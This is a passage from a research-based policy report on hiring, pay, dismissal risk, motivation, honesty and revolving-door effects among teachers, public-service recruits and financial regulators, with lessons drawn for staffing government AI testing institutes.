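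Dee, James and Wyckoff (2019), in *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*, note that visiting experts' ratings rose by amounts similar to principals' ratings, which is some evidence that principals weren't simply giving higher marks to threatened colleagues. They also describe school leaders in the city who manipulated attendance and course credits to meet targets for their schools. Those figures didn't enter teachers' IMPACT scores, but the episode shows that people under evaluation may manipulate records they control.

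The district changed IMPACT in 2012 in response to complaints and its own results. It reduced the weight of test scores and split the Effective category in half, renaming the lower half "Developing." Teachers in that group faced dismissal if they hadn't improved after three years. A teacher who averaged 3.0 out of 4 in observations and 2.8 on everything else would score 100 × (0.75 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 2.8) = 295, which was safe under the old rules but not under the new ones. Dee and colleagues found that an imminent threat of dismissal still made weak teachers more likely to leave, though the evidence that those who returned improved was more qualified. According to NCTQ's *More evidence that teacher evaluation works*, the increase in departures was again 11 percentage points.

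### Who replaced the teachers who left

Teachers' departures help pupils only if the replacements are better. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (Adnot, Dee and colleagues, 2017) examined how achievement in Washington changed when teachers left and were replaced. When a low performer under IMPACT left, pupils' achievement rose by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in mathematics. The mathematics gain would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. When other teachers left, achievement usually fell, although the change could have been due to chance. Across all departures, mathematics achievement rose by 0.08 standard deviations.

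These gains mattered most in poor neighbourhoods, where 90 per cent of the turnover among low performers occurred, according to Education Next's *D.C.’s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* (2017). But when a highly effective teacher left, Education Week (2019) reported, the replacement usually had a lower IMPACT score, and pupils lost at least two months of learning in reading.

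Washington also improved its hiring. Its TeachDC system vets candidates in several stages, and those with higher scores become stronger teachers, according to FutureEd (2021). The Rwandan researchers thought more careful screening would do little to find good teachers. Washington's experience suggests that an employer can learn more from several stages of assessment than from exam results alone, but Washington could screen this way only because enough people applied.

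### Dallas: paying proven teachers to work in weak schools

The Dallas school district rated its teachers under a new system of evaluation and pay. It then used the ratings to staff its lowest-achieving schools under the Accelerating Campus Excellence (ACE) programme. Teachers with strong records could earn a supplement if they agreed to work in these schools, and the supplement was larger for those with better ratings.

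In April 2015, about 180 highly rated teachers met the principals of the first six ACE schools at a recruitment fair, according to Dallas ISD's *Recruitment fair connects high-performing teachers with ACE principals* (2015). FutureEd reports that four-fifths of the teachers and principals in ACE schools were new to them, and that all had been rigorously screened. By 2019, more than 400 teachers were taking part. One of them, with 13 years' experience, told The Texas Tribune (2019) that she earned about $70,000 including a bonus. Her salary was higher than the average for Texas teachers with more than 20 years' experience.

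Morgan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Attracting and Retaining Highly Effective Educators in Hard-to-Staff Schools* that pupils' achievement rose immediately and the gains lasted while the programme continued. When the district later withdrew most of the supplements, many of the most effective teachers left and test scores fell.

The withdrawal is the most useful part of the evidence. ACE replaced principals, changed most of the staff and added other resources all at once, so we can't tell how much of the first improvement came from the money. The departures show that pay had been keeping many of the strongest teachers in these schools. Some of the later fall in scores may have come from losing other support, since the programme was designed to give each school extra resources for three years.

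ACE also avoided a weakness of the Rwandan contract, under which inexperienced candidates had to guess whether they would win a bonus. Teachers in Dallas already had their ratings when they decided whether to move, so they knew what the job would pay. The supplements moved good teachers to the children who needed them most, although the schools they left elsewhere in the district had to replace them. An AI testing institute could similarly reserve a supplement for people with proven records who take its hardest posts.

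Dallas still links pay to evaluation. The district's head of personnel said it retains more than 90 per cent of its most effective teachers each year and loses fewer teachers than comparable districts (Dallas ISD, 2025). Those are the district's own figures, and they don't show how many would have stayed under ordinary pay.

### Fewer people wanted to teach

From 2009, the Obama administration used $4.35 billion in competitive grants, along with exemptions from federal rules, to encourage states to adopt tougher teacher evaluation. Many states also weakened teachers' job protection. States acted at different times, so researchers could compare those that had adopted the reforms with those that hadn't yet.

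*Teacher Accountability Reforms and the Supply and Quality of New Teachers* (Kraft, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) found that the reforms reduced the number of newly licensed teachers and left more posts unfilled, particularly in schools that already had trouble hiring. NCTQ, a group that campaigns for better teaching, puts the fall in new licences at 16 per cent. But a smaller share of new teachers had attended unselective colleges.

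Both changes can happen while the supply of good candidates shrinks. Suppose a state licenses 100 new teachers a year, including 20 from unselective colleges. After a reform it licenses 84, including 10 from those colleges. Their share has fallen from 20 to about 12 per cent, so the average recruit looks better by this measure. But the number from other colleges has also fallen, from 80 to 74. A college's selectivity also poorly predicts how well its graduates teach.

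Kraft and colleagues think the likely causes were lower job security, satisfaction and autonomy. It isn't clear that many teachers lost their jobs. Chalkbeat's *Did new evaluations and weaker tenure make fewer people want to become* reports that the study suggests the reforms may have put people off simply by making teaching seem less secure or enjoyable. A student choosing a career can't easily check how often schools dismiss teachers, but she can read that the law has become stricter. Someone considering a job at the American AI centre, where a recruit may lose her post after a one-year trial, is in a similar position.

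### The extra pay needed to offset the risk

A job with a greater risk of dismissal has to pay more to be equally attractive. If a candidate has a probability *p* of being dismissed each year and dismissal would cost her *L*, she needs about *pL* in extra annual pay, and more if she dislikes risk.

In the first section's worked example, a flat £150,000 attracted everyone with an ability of up to 1.5. Suppose the institute starts dismissing 5 per cent of its testers a year, and each dismissed tester loses £150,000 through missed earnings and a weaker next job. If the institute's ratings are mostly noise, everybody faces the same 5 per cent risk, which makes the job worth £7,500 less. Only candidates with an ability of up to 1.425 now accept, so the institute loses its strongest recruits. Paying everyone £7,500 more would win them back, but the institute would then be spending more to attract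 the same people as before.

Accurate ratings change this. Suppose a strong tester has a 1 per cent chance of dismissal and a weak one has a 15 per cent chance. With the extra £7,500, the strong tester is £6,000 better off than under the old terms, and the weak one is £15,000 worse off. The same raise and threat of dismissal now attract strong candidates and discourage weak ones, but only if candidates know roughly how good they are.

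Rothstein (2015), in *Teacher Quality Policy When Supply Matters*, simulated a labour market in which teachers gradually learn how good they are and decide whether to stay. Bonuses had little effect on who taught, because they changed expected pay only modestly. Giving fewer teachers permanent posts had a larger effect, but schools had to raise salaries substantially to keep enough staff. The benefits of both policies exceeded their costs. In the working-paper version, however, the benefits nearly vanished and most of the costs remained when the performance measure didn't match what teachers contributed. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how teachers respond to pay and risk.

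Many American school systems did the opposite of what Rothstein recommends. The Shanker Institute's *Labor Market Behavior Actually Matters In Labor Market-Based Education Reform* points out that they made teaching riskier while freezing salaries or making teachers pay more for their benefits.

### No average benefit across the states

Even with fewer recruits, the reforms could have helped pupils if they had improved the teachers who remained. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) tested this nationwide in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*. The reforms took place in 44 states and Washington, D.C., and the study used test results from 2009 to 2018, according to the UNC School of Education.

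The average effect on achievement was close to zero. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of 0.015 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil by less than one percentile point. They also ruled out a rise of one percentage point in high school graduation or college enrolment. This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small sample.

Results varied between states around that average. According to The Hechinger Report, an earlier version of the study found that pupils did better in about half a dozen states and worse in another half a dozen. Some of that variation could be due to chance, as is expected when an effect is estimated separately for dozens of states. Bleiberg and colleagues found little evidence that states did any better if their evaluation systems were more rigorous on paper.

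Possible reasons for the failure include political opposition, a lack of capacity to run the new systems, and the absence of higher pay to compensate for less job security. A reform that succeeds in one city may also not work in others, and local control of American schools makes it hard to apply any reform consistently.

### Ratings, pay and replacements

Practice in schools often differed greatly from the written rules. Dee and colleagues report that Kraft and Gilmour surveyed 24 states with new evaluation systems and found that in most of them about 95 per cent of teachers were still rated effective or better. In Washington, by contrast, 15 per cent of teachers had one of the two lowest ratings in 2011–12 and 16 per cent had the highest. Principals elsewhere wanted to avoid conflict and doubted that the district would remove a teacher with a low rating, according to Education Next's *Has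 Evaluation Reform Chased Away Competent Would-Be Teachers?*.

A rating that nearly everyone passes gives an employer no basis for rewarding strong staff or removing weak ones. It can still deter applicants, who have heard about the new rules but don't know how leniently schools apply them. A state could lose recruits without improving its existing workforce. The same could happen at an AI testing body if managers who work closely with a small team avoid giving anyone a low rating. Washington made such leniency harder by using observers from outside the school.

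Pay is another difference. Washington offered large permanent raises alongside the threat of dismissal, and Dallas paid teachers more for agreeing to work in difficult schools. Wisconsin fits this pattern less well because Act 10 cut most teachers' take-home pay. Its districts with flexible pay could still offer strong teachers more than neighbouring districts did, which was enough to attract them from elsewhere in the state but not to enlarge the profession.

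Bonuses alone aren't enough, though. Dee and Wyckoff describe a randomised trial in Nashville that offered mathematics teachers up to $15,000 for their pupils' results but didn't improve test scores. The three-year trial studied existing teachers, so it is weak evidence about who a permanent scheme would attract. In Cincinnati, rigorous evaluation with mostly informal consequences raised pupils' achievement by 0.1 standard deviations. Some of the improvement in Washington, which also gave teachers coaches, may therefore have come from showing teachers what to change rather than from bonuses or fear of dismissal.

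Finally, an employer needs people to replace those who leave. James Wyckoff told Education Week that Washington's applicants were "on average, pretty good", and that this probably isn't true everywhere. *TLM Responses to Statewide Reform* (Brunner, 2019) reviews studies that found urban districts with high-stakes evaluation also tended to lose their weaker teachers. But a rural school that dismisses its only physics teacher may not find a better one, or may not find a replacement at all.

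No study has varied the three conditions separately, so this explanation fits the cases but remains untested. For AI oversight, a supply of replacements may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose an institute dismisses a tester who catches 50 per cent of serious flaws, takes six months to fill the post, and hires someone who catches 70 per cent. The new tester needs another 15 months to make up for the flaws missed while the post was empty. If testers usually stay for two years, the institute gains very little from the replacement.

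## Public-service recruitment in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda: whether pay drives out the motivated

Better terms bring in more applicants, but some of the newcomers may care less about the work. When Zambia created a civil service post for rural health workers in 2010, the health ministry's director of human resources wondered whether recruits who saw themselves as civil servants would still feel connected to their communities. Employers of AI overseers have reason to worry about this too, because nobody can fully check how hard a tester looked for a flaw, and the employer depends partly on her wanting to find it.

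Economists use the term "public service motivation" for the wish to do work that benefits others, and they measure it with questionnaires or experiments. They call people who put a high value on helping others "prosocial".

### Diluting the pool or driving people out

In the first section's worked example, every candidate valued the institute's mission at £60,000. Suppose instead that this value is spread evenly across candidates from nothing to £60,000, regardless of ability. The table shows the average value that applicants at each ability level place on the mission when the institute pays £150,000 and when it pays £170,000.

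| Ability | Outside pay, in £ thousands | Average mission value at a wage of 150 | Average mission value at a wage of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.7 | 170 | 40 | 30 |
| 1.9 | 190 | 50 | 40 |
| 2.1 | 210 | 60 | 50 |
| 2.3 | 230 | Nobody applies | 60 |

The higher wage attracts people who care less about the mission, but it doesn't put off anyone who would have applied before. The most able applicants are fully committed at either wage, since they give up the most pay to take the job. An institute that can pick the very best therefore gets more able recruits who are just as committed, while one that hires at random gets slightly less committed recruits.

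Higher pay can drive motivated people out only if it makes the job less attractive to them. It could do that by changing their beliefs about the work.

### Mexico: a third more pay

In the summer of 2011 Mexico's federal government recruited 350 community development agents to work in 167 of the country's most deprived municipalities. The agents' job was to find out which public services were lacking and work with local authorities to improve them. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) used the drive to test the effect of pay.

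The government advertised the jobs at colleges in 106 places. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. People who phoned about the job heard only the wage for the place where they had seen the advertisement. A total of 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam, which included a reasoning test, a personality questionnaire and 40 statements about politics, civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice. Applicants agreed or disagreed with these statements, and their answers were used to score their public service motivation.

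Where the government offered higher pay, the average applicant did better on the reasoning test, had a personality better suited to work and had earned more in other jobs. Applicants also had stronger public service motivation. That contradicts the worked example, in which ability and commitment are unrelated and higher pay dilutes the pool. Dal Bó and colleagues show that higher pay can raise both ability and motivation if abler people also tend to be more motivated, because the wage that attracts abler applicants then attracts more motivated ones too.

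The questionnaire is a weak point because applicants answered it as part of a hiring exam, so they had reason to sound public-spirited. Those who hoped for the higher wage had more reason than the others. The experiment also measured who applied for the job and who accepted it, but not how well they later did it.

Raising the wage by a third led to 26 per cent more applications and a 35 per cent increase in the share of job offers that filled a post. That share could have fallen instead, because although a higher wage makes any given applicant more likely to accept, it also attracts people with better alternatives, who are more likely to refuse.

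Much of the improvement came from officials reaching more of the candidates who expected the higher wage. They phoned the chosen candidates three or four weeks after the exam and kept trying for about a week. The EU's AI Office, which has lost candidates during long waits, may have a similar problem. Candidates in Mexico were less likely to accept posts that were far away or in places with more drug-related killings, but higher pay helped fill jobs in the worse municipalities.

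### Zambia: two posters for one job

The Zambian experiment tested the effect of career prospects and professional standing, with no difference in pay. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues worked with the government as it recruited two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. The assistants would visit households, give advice and refer people to clinics. Churches and charities had previously organised such work, often with volunteers.

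The researchers randomly split 48 districts in half. In one half, the recruitment poster presented the job as the start of a career in the health service, promising contact with medical experts and listing possible future jobs, including nurse and clinical officer. In the other half, the poster stressed preventing illness among family and neighbours. Entry requirements were the same, and neither poster gave a wage because the government hadn't yet set one. The government later paid the assistants $290 a month, compared with $530 for a newly qualified nurse.

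Both posters offered status, the career poster through membership of a profession and the community poster through the chance to become a respected local leader. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of promotion prospects from that of professional standing.

After hiring, all recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so both groups had the same incentives. At the start and again in 2013, the researchers asked each recruit to divide 50 beans among cards naming the job's benefits. Recruits who had answered the career poster initially put 16 per cent of their beans on a good future career, and the others put 12 per cent. By 2013 the figures were 16 and 15 per cent, so any difference in performance probably came from who had applied.

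The career poster attracted applicants who had better exam results and were more ambitious, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also less prosocial on average, judging by whether they expected to stay in the community and how closely they identified with it. But that difference could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for dilution is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

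Local panels of five people then chose the recruits. An interviewee with no outstanding quality had a 9 per cent chance of being chosen. Having one of the top three exam scores raised that chance by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the three most prosocial raised it by 3 to 7. The panels therefore mostly picked able people, and the most able applicants were about equally prosocial whichever poster they had answered, as in the worked example. The two groups of recruits had the same average prosociality score, but those who had answered the career poster had better exam results. If the panels had drawn names at random, the career group would probably have been slightly less prosocial.

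| Outcome | With the community poster | Change with the career poster |
|---|---|---|
| Household visits per worker over 18 months | 319 | +94 |
| Community meetings per health post over 18 months | 20 | +17 |
| Births per health centre per quarter | 45, before the workers started | +14 |
| Young children with up-to-date immunisations | 5.8% | +4.7 points |
| Underweight children | 21% | −5.3 points |
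| Workers still making visits after a year | 82% | +0.2 points |

Workers reported their own visits by text message, and the ministry's records and interviews with households broadly confirmed these reports, so the career group probably did not just report more. The two groups worked similar hours, which suggests the career recruits organised their time better. Their visits were no shorter, and much of the increase in visits came from returning to the same households, as the job required.

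The fall in the share of children who were underweight is the most striking result, but also one of the least certain. The researchers weighed 582 children, and the data are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of about 11 percentage points. The evidence on visits and on births at health centres is stronger. The areas served by career recruits also did better on a combined measure of health practices and outcomes, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

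The evidence counts against another possible explanation, that the community recruits were discouraged when they found they had joined a career service. More of them should then have left, but only 4 per cent dropped out during training and later departures were equal. The gap in visits also persisted, at 30 to 34 visits in each six-month period, even as the community recruits' total fell from 167 in the first period to 60 in the third.

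Exam scores and other measured traits explain only 44 per cent of the gap in visits. So the ministry could not have got the same result by raising its entry requirements, which exclude people but don't persuade better ones to apply.

Few assistants had advanced along the advertised career path by 2019. Only five of the original 307 had applied for higher-level professional training, and three had received a place and study leave. The poster cost the government nothing extra in wages, but if an employer keeps advertising promotions it rarely makes, later applicants will probably stop believing it.

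A government AI institute can also offer career prospects, and testers who join for a "tour of duty" may already count on them. But in Zambia the better jobs were in the same health service, whereas a tester's next job may well be at a company she has tested. To offer career prospects within the institute, it would need senior technical posts and contracts long enough for people to reach them. The AI Office's six-year limit on contract staff makes that difficult.

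### Uganda: when pay changes what the job seems to be

BRAC, a large development organisation, recruits community health promoters in Uganda who combine health work with commercial activity. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, tested how advertised earnings affected who wanted this job by giving different groups of women different monthly figures for the same post. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* puts the total sample at 11,708 women. According to BRAC University's summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, 6,845 took part in an experiment on beliefs about the job and 4,863 were potential applicants in a recruitment experiment.

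Higher advertised earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill each vacancy. But the women thought a better-paid promoter would do less good for the community, and those with strong prosocial preferences were less likely to apply for the better-paid job. Deserranno found that women with these preferences stayed longer and performed better as promoters.

Candidates used the advertised figure as a signal, to guess something they couldn't see directly. If a job mixes selling with helping, high earnings suggest a lot of selling. Suppose the institute in the worked example raises its wage by £20,000, and a committed candidate concludes that its mission is worth £30,000 to her rather than £60,000. The job is now worth £10,000 less to her, so the rise drives her out. It attracts someone who never cared about the mission, because that person is £20,000 better off.

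An employer that exaggerates earnings may also lose the people it recruits. Ashraf and colleagues cite Deserranno's finding that promoters who were disappointed by their earnings were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years than the others.

### Why motivation fell in one country and not in the others

The type of job explains part of the difference. Mexico's agents did not sell anything, so a higher wage gave candidates little reason to think the job involved less public service. In Zambia, the career poster advertised a path towards nursing and other medical work, which an ambitious person could want in order to help others.

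Pay information has most effect on candidates who know little else about the post. Ugandan women used the earnings figure to judge whether the job was more about commerce or service. In Mexico, by contrast, the advertisement gave applicants a general description of the job, and those who phoned heard the wage afterwards. BRAC might have kept more of its prosocial candidates by describing a promoter's work in more detail. Deserranno's results suggest this, but the study did not test it.

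Mexico's result also applies to a particular range of pay. The lower wage was at about the 65th percentile of wages in the region and the higher one at about the 80th, so even the lower offer would have appealed to people who mainly wanted the money. Raising a very low wage to an ordinary one might reduce the share of motivated applicants more, because the original applicants would have had little reason to apply except the mission.

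The three employers also had different amounts of choice among applicants. Mexico excluded the 379 applicants with the lowest reasoning scores and then drew names at random from groups with similar scores. Its recruits' motivation therefore depended on the whole pool, which had improved. Zambia's panels had nearly five interviewees for each job and hired the most able. BRAC found it harder to fill vacancies when it advertised lower earnings, and an employer in that position has to take people it would otherwise reject.

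Less prosocial recruits aren't always worse at the job. In Rwanda, recruits' generosity had little to do with how well they taught, whereas in Uganda the more prosocial promoters performed better. An employer needs to know whether its job is more like the Rwandan or the Ugandan one before it gives up good applicants to protect motivation.

Changing the recruitment offer doesn't always help, either. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone. They found that community monitoring and financial incentives had benefits, with limited crowding out of motivation, but reported "no good news" on recruitment.

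Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold if people know that the work has social value, selectors can recognise ability, and other jobs reward ability more than this one does. Clearly, most people in the field know that AI testing at a government institute has social value, and other jobs reward ability more. But it is doubtful that selectors can recognise ability, because an overseer's skill is so hard to observe. If an institute can't tell which applicants are the most able, it can't rely on their commitment to offset the dilution of motivation that higher pay may cause.

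Candidates for AI oversight usually know the field well, so a higher salary at a government institute probably wouldn't make them doubt its purpose. They might react differently if an evaluator raised salaries with money from the companies it evaluates. They could take this as a sign that the work had become a service to those companies, and the people most concerned about independence would be the first to look for work elsewhere.

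### Selecting for honesty

An overseer can be skilled and motivated but still misreport what she finds. Researchers have used dice games, in which participants can cheat without risk of exposure, to study whether honest people choose public service.

Hanna and Wang (2017) used such a game in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*. According to *Dishonest students prefer government careers*, a summary by the British think tank IEA, 669 students close to graduation in Bangalore, India, each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results. Higher totals earned them more money. An honest student would average 147 points and would exceed about 173 only once in a hundred attempts. About seven of the 669 should therefore have passed that level by luck, but 34 per cent did, or roughly 227 students. The researchers couldn't be sure that any particular student had lied, but most of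 those 227 must have.

The students who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. The Crimson's *Kennedy School Study Links Cheating to Public Service* (2013), reporting an earlier version of the research, put the difference at 6.3 per cent. The researchers also gave the game to government nurses, and those with above-median dice totals were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. This is some evidence that the game measures more than a willingness to cheat in games.

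Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark. In December 2014 they invited students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to play an online version. Each student guessed the result of a roll, saw the die, and only then reported the guess. An honest student would be right one time in six. If a student claims to be right in a share *w* of the rolls, an estimate of how often she cheats is

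*c* = (6*w* − 1)/5

A student who claims to be right half the time therefore has an estimated cheating rate of 40 per cent. Barfort and colleagues estimated that 14 to 17 per cent of the students hardly cheated and 17 to 23 per cent cheated almost every time. Those who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

Money probably explains much of the contrast. In Denmark, students who cared a lot about wages cheated more and were less drawn to public service, where pay is relatively low. Students who gave away more money in another experiment cheated less and were more likely to prefer public service. Differences in these two motives accounted for 30 per cent of the link between honesty and career choice.

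Government jobs in India may be more lucrative than private ones. Ashraf and colleagues cite research from rural Andhra Pradesh in which regular civil-service teachers earned more than five times as much as contract teachers who were at least as effective. Officials may also be able to take bribes or collect their salaries while absent. Someone who cares mainly about money and doesn't mind cheating would then choose the private sector in Copenhagen and the government in Bangalore. Hanna and Wang found that prosocial students in India were less likely to want government jobs, which fits this explanation.

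But the two studies can't show whether salaries or opportunities for corruption matter more, since India and Denmark differ in both. The students were also stating preferences, and some will have taken other jobs. In an email to The Crimson, Wang warned that her results didn't necessarily apply outside India. Research in Indonesia cited by Barfort and colleagues found no link between wanting a public sector job and taking part in bribery in an experimental game.

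In *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, 441 prospective public employees in Denmark played a dice game, and those with stronger public service motivation cheated much less. In a second study, of 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries, participants cheated more where corruption was more common. A corrupt public service may attract dishonest recruits who then keep it corrupt.

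Raising public pay may attract dishonest candidates. When Barfort and colleagues asked Danish students to choose between public and private jobs at various wages, more of the dishonest students chose public jobs when public wages were higher. These choices were hypothetical, unlike the real applications in Mexico, but Denmark resembles AI oversight in that industry pays much more than government. Low pay may currently keep some dishonest candidates out of government testing institutes, but it also keeps out many able and honest ones.

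Selecting better for ability wouldn't solve this problem. In Zambia, panels that picked the most able applicants also got prosocial ones, but Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants in India wouldn't change the average propensity for corruption. Barfort and colleagues also found no relationship between ability and honesty in Denmark. So an employer has to check honesty separately, and it can't just add a dice game to its interviews, because candidates who wanted the job would report modest totals. An AI institute could instead give new testers some evaluations whose results it already knows, without telling them which ones, and see whether they report what they find.

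## Financial regulators: pay gaps and moves to industry

Even an honest overseer may be tempted by a better-paid job in the industry she checks. American financial regulators have faced this problem for decades. Bank examiners check whether a bank's loans and controls are sound. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, take firms and their managers to court. Both could earn more in industry, and many eventually move there. This movement between a regulator and its industry is usually called the revolving door.

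### How pay in finance pulled away

In 1980 the average American finance worker earned about as much as the average worker in the rest of the private sector, but by 2006 earned 70 per cent more, according to *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012). Some of that gap reflected better education, but finance workers still earned 50 per cent more than people with similar schooling. Their earnings had also become riskier, which explains up to half of this 50 per cent premium.

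The pay gap at the top grew much faster. Philippon and Reshef compared the pay of top financial executives with the highest salaries among regulators who weren't political appointees. The ratio rose from 10 in 1980 to over 60 in 2005, or to 40 excluding bonuses.

From these measurements, Philippon and Reshef infer that it was "impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly skilled financial workers", and suggest this as a possible reason for lax oversight before the financial crisis of 2007–09. They didn't measure regulators' skills or look at who applied and who left.

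"Impossible" is probably too strong. Few examiners could become top executives, so the 50 per cent premium is a better guide to what most of them gave up. Philippon and Reshef also measured regulators' pay by the salary of the government's senior career managers, although the SEC had moved to its own pay system in 2002. And some people accept lower pay because they value the work. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026), in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, studied 4,500 SEC staff and found that Democrats outnumber Republicans four to one. They attribute this to the SEC attracting people who value public service. A regulator that relies on its mission to make up for low pay may therefore recruit people with similar politics.

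Regulation may affect the pay gap. Skilled workers left finance after the strict rules of the 1930s and returned when Congress and the regulators relaxed those rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Philippon and Reshef think the rules were an important cause of these shifts, and they expected effective new regulation after the 2008 financial crisis to bring pay in finance back down. If they are right, deregulation makes it harder to recruit regulators just as banks gain more freedom to take risks.

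### Separate pay scales

Most federal professionals are on a general pay scale with 15 grades. In 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed, Congress let the main federal banking agencies set their own pay and told them to keep it comparable with one another's. Congress gave the SEC similar authority in 2002.

According to *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), the top base salary on the general scale was $23,000 to $29,000 below the level at which a restriction on later jobs applies, which was $172,400 in 2021. At the SEC and several banking agencies, by contrast, enough staff had base pay around that level for the researchers to study how they responded to it. Staff also receive a location supplement. At the SEC's 2018 rate for San Francisco, this would bring a base salary of $172,400 to about $240,000.

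Like the technical allowance at Britain's AI Security Institute, a separate pay scale narrows the gap with industry but does not close it. It also needs updating, because industry pay can rise much faster than a government revises its scales.

### Who leaves in a boom

Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, built a model in which people of different ability choose between banking and regulation. Regulators get benefits besides their salary, such as the satisfaction of public service or skills they can use later. The model predicts that bankers are more skilled than regulators on average and that their pay depends more on performance. It also predicts that in a boom, banks hire away the best regulators and misbehaviour increases.

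The testing institute in the first section shows how this can happen. The outside job pays £100,000 × *a*, where *a* is a person's ability, so the institute's flat wage of £150,000 and a mission worth £60,000 attract everyone with an ability of up to 2.1. If a boom raises outside pay to £120,000 × *a*, the limit falls to 1.75. On that section's bell curve of ability, the institute loses about a fifth of its staff, including all of its most able people, even though its own terms haven't changed.

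In a longer version of the model, young regulators build up skills and the best of them move to banking in mid-career. The chance to move is part of what attracts them to regulation. A rule that blocked these moves might keep some experienced staff but deter good recruits.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked for these patterns in the careers of 34,064 people who had worked for American banking regulators, using CVs from a professional networking site. More regulators did leave for the private sector in good times. Net of departures, the agencies gained more staff in states and years where local banks made lower profits, held more bad loans or failed more often.

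Regulators with more education left sooner. Stays also became shorter over time. About 88 per cent of people who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Part of this fall may be due to what people left off their CVs. Someone who spent a single year at a regulator in 1988 may have omitted it from a CV she posted decades later, which would make the older group appear to have stayed longer than it did.

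The evidence supports only part of Bond and Glode's account. Lucca and colleagues found that booms drew regulators away, but they found no significant difference in this response between more and less educated regulators. Education is only a rough measure of ability, so the best examiners may still have been more likely to leave. Moves between regulation and the private sector were less than half as common as job changes within the private sector.

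Regulators can cause similar losses themselves. In early 2025 the SEC offered eligible staff $50,000 to resign or retire. A flat payment like this is most attractive to people who were already about to retire or take a good job elsewhere, since someone with no other offer would have to live on it.

### Lenient to please an employer, or tough to impress one

A regulator who hopes to join the industry might go easy on firms that could hire her. Or she might pursue difficult cases to show her skill, since firms want to hire people who know the rules and can win. Researchers have found evidence of both.

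deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, tested these explanations on the SEC's trial lawyers. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 336 lawyers and civil lawsuits from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive than their colleagues in referring cases to the Justice Department or naming chief executives as defendants.

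Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that lawsuits can't show what happened to cases that never reached court. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached that stage. An SEC lawyer could help a future employer more discreetly by dropping a case early than by arguing it badly.

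Data on banking regulators' careers also count against the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. If firms rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should move to industry when enforcement is strict. Lucca and colleagues found that more moved at those times, and that even more people joined the regulators. They admit the test is crude, because it can't rule out favours by individual regulators.

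Former regulators seem to be useful to the firms that hire them. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) followed executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015. Over that period, the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 per cent. Former regulators earned a salary premium. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry.

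Investors might welcome a former regulator because she has influence with her old agency or because she manages risk well. Shive and Forster found that measures of a firm's risk fell and its risk management activity increased in the quarter after it hired a former regulator, especially if she came from an agency that monitors financial risk directly. They found no such effect at unregulated firms. These results are consistent with firms hiring former regulators for their expertise, but a firm that had already decided to take fewer risks might also hire one to help.

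The evidence of leniency is clearer for patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other prospective employers, particularly when those firms were hiring. The extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them, so better applications don't explain the higher grant rates.

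SEC trial lawyers and patent examiners can impress prospective employers in different ways. A trial lawyer shows her skill in front of the firms that might hire her, so a weak performance would do her little good. A patent examiner can give one applicant something valuable without many other people noticing. An AI evaluator who reports privately to a single developer may be more like the patent examiner.

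Most of these studies look back from the jobs people eventually took, which makes it hard to tell, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues point out, whether the hope of a job changed someone's behaviour or her behaviour attracted the offer. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who moved between government and industry enforced more strictly than those who didn't, but the same difficulty applies. Those who moved may have been stricter because of their career prospects, or because able and energetic people do more in every job.

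### Promotion at the SEC

A regulator can also reward good work with promotion. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz (2021) tested whether promotion incentives affect enforcement at the SEC. His study is the closest evidence on accountability-linked pay for overseers, although the SEC doesn't pay its attorneys a set amount per case.

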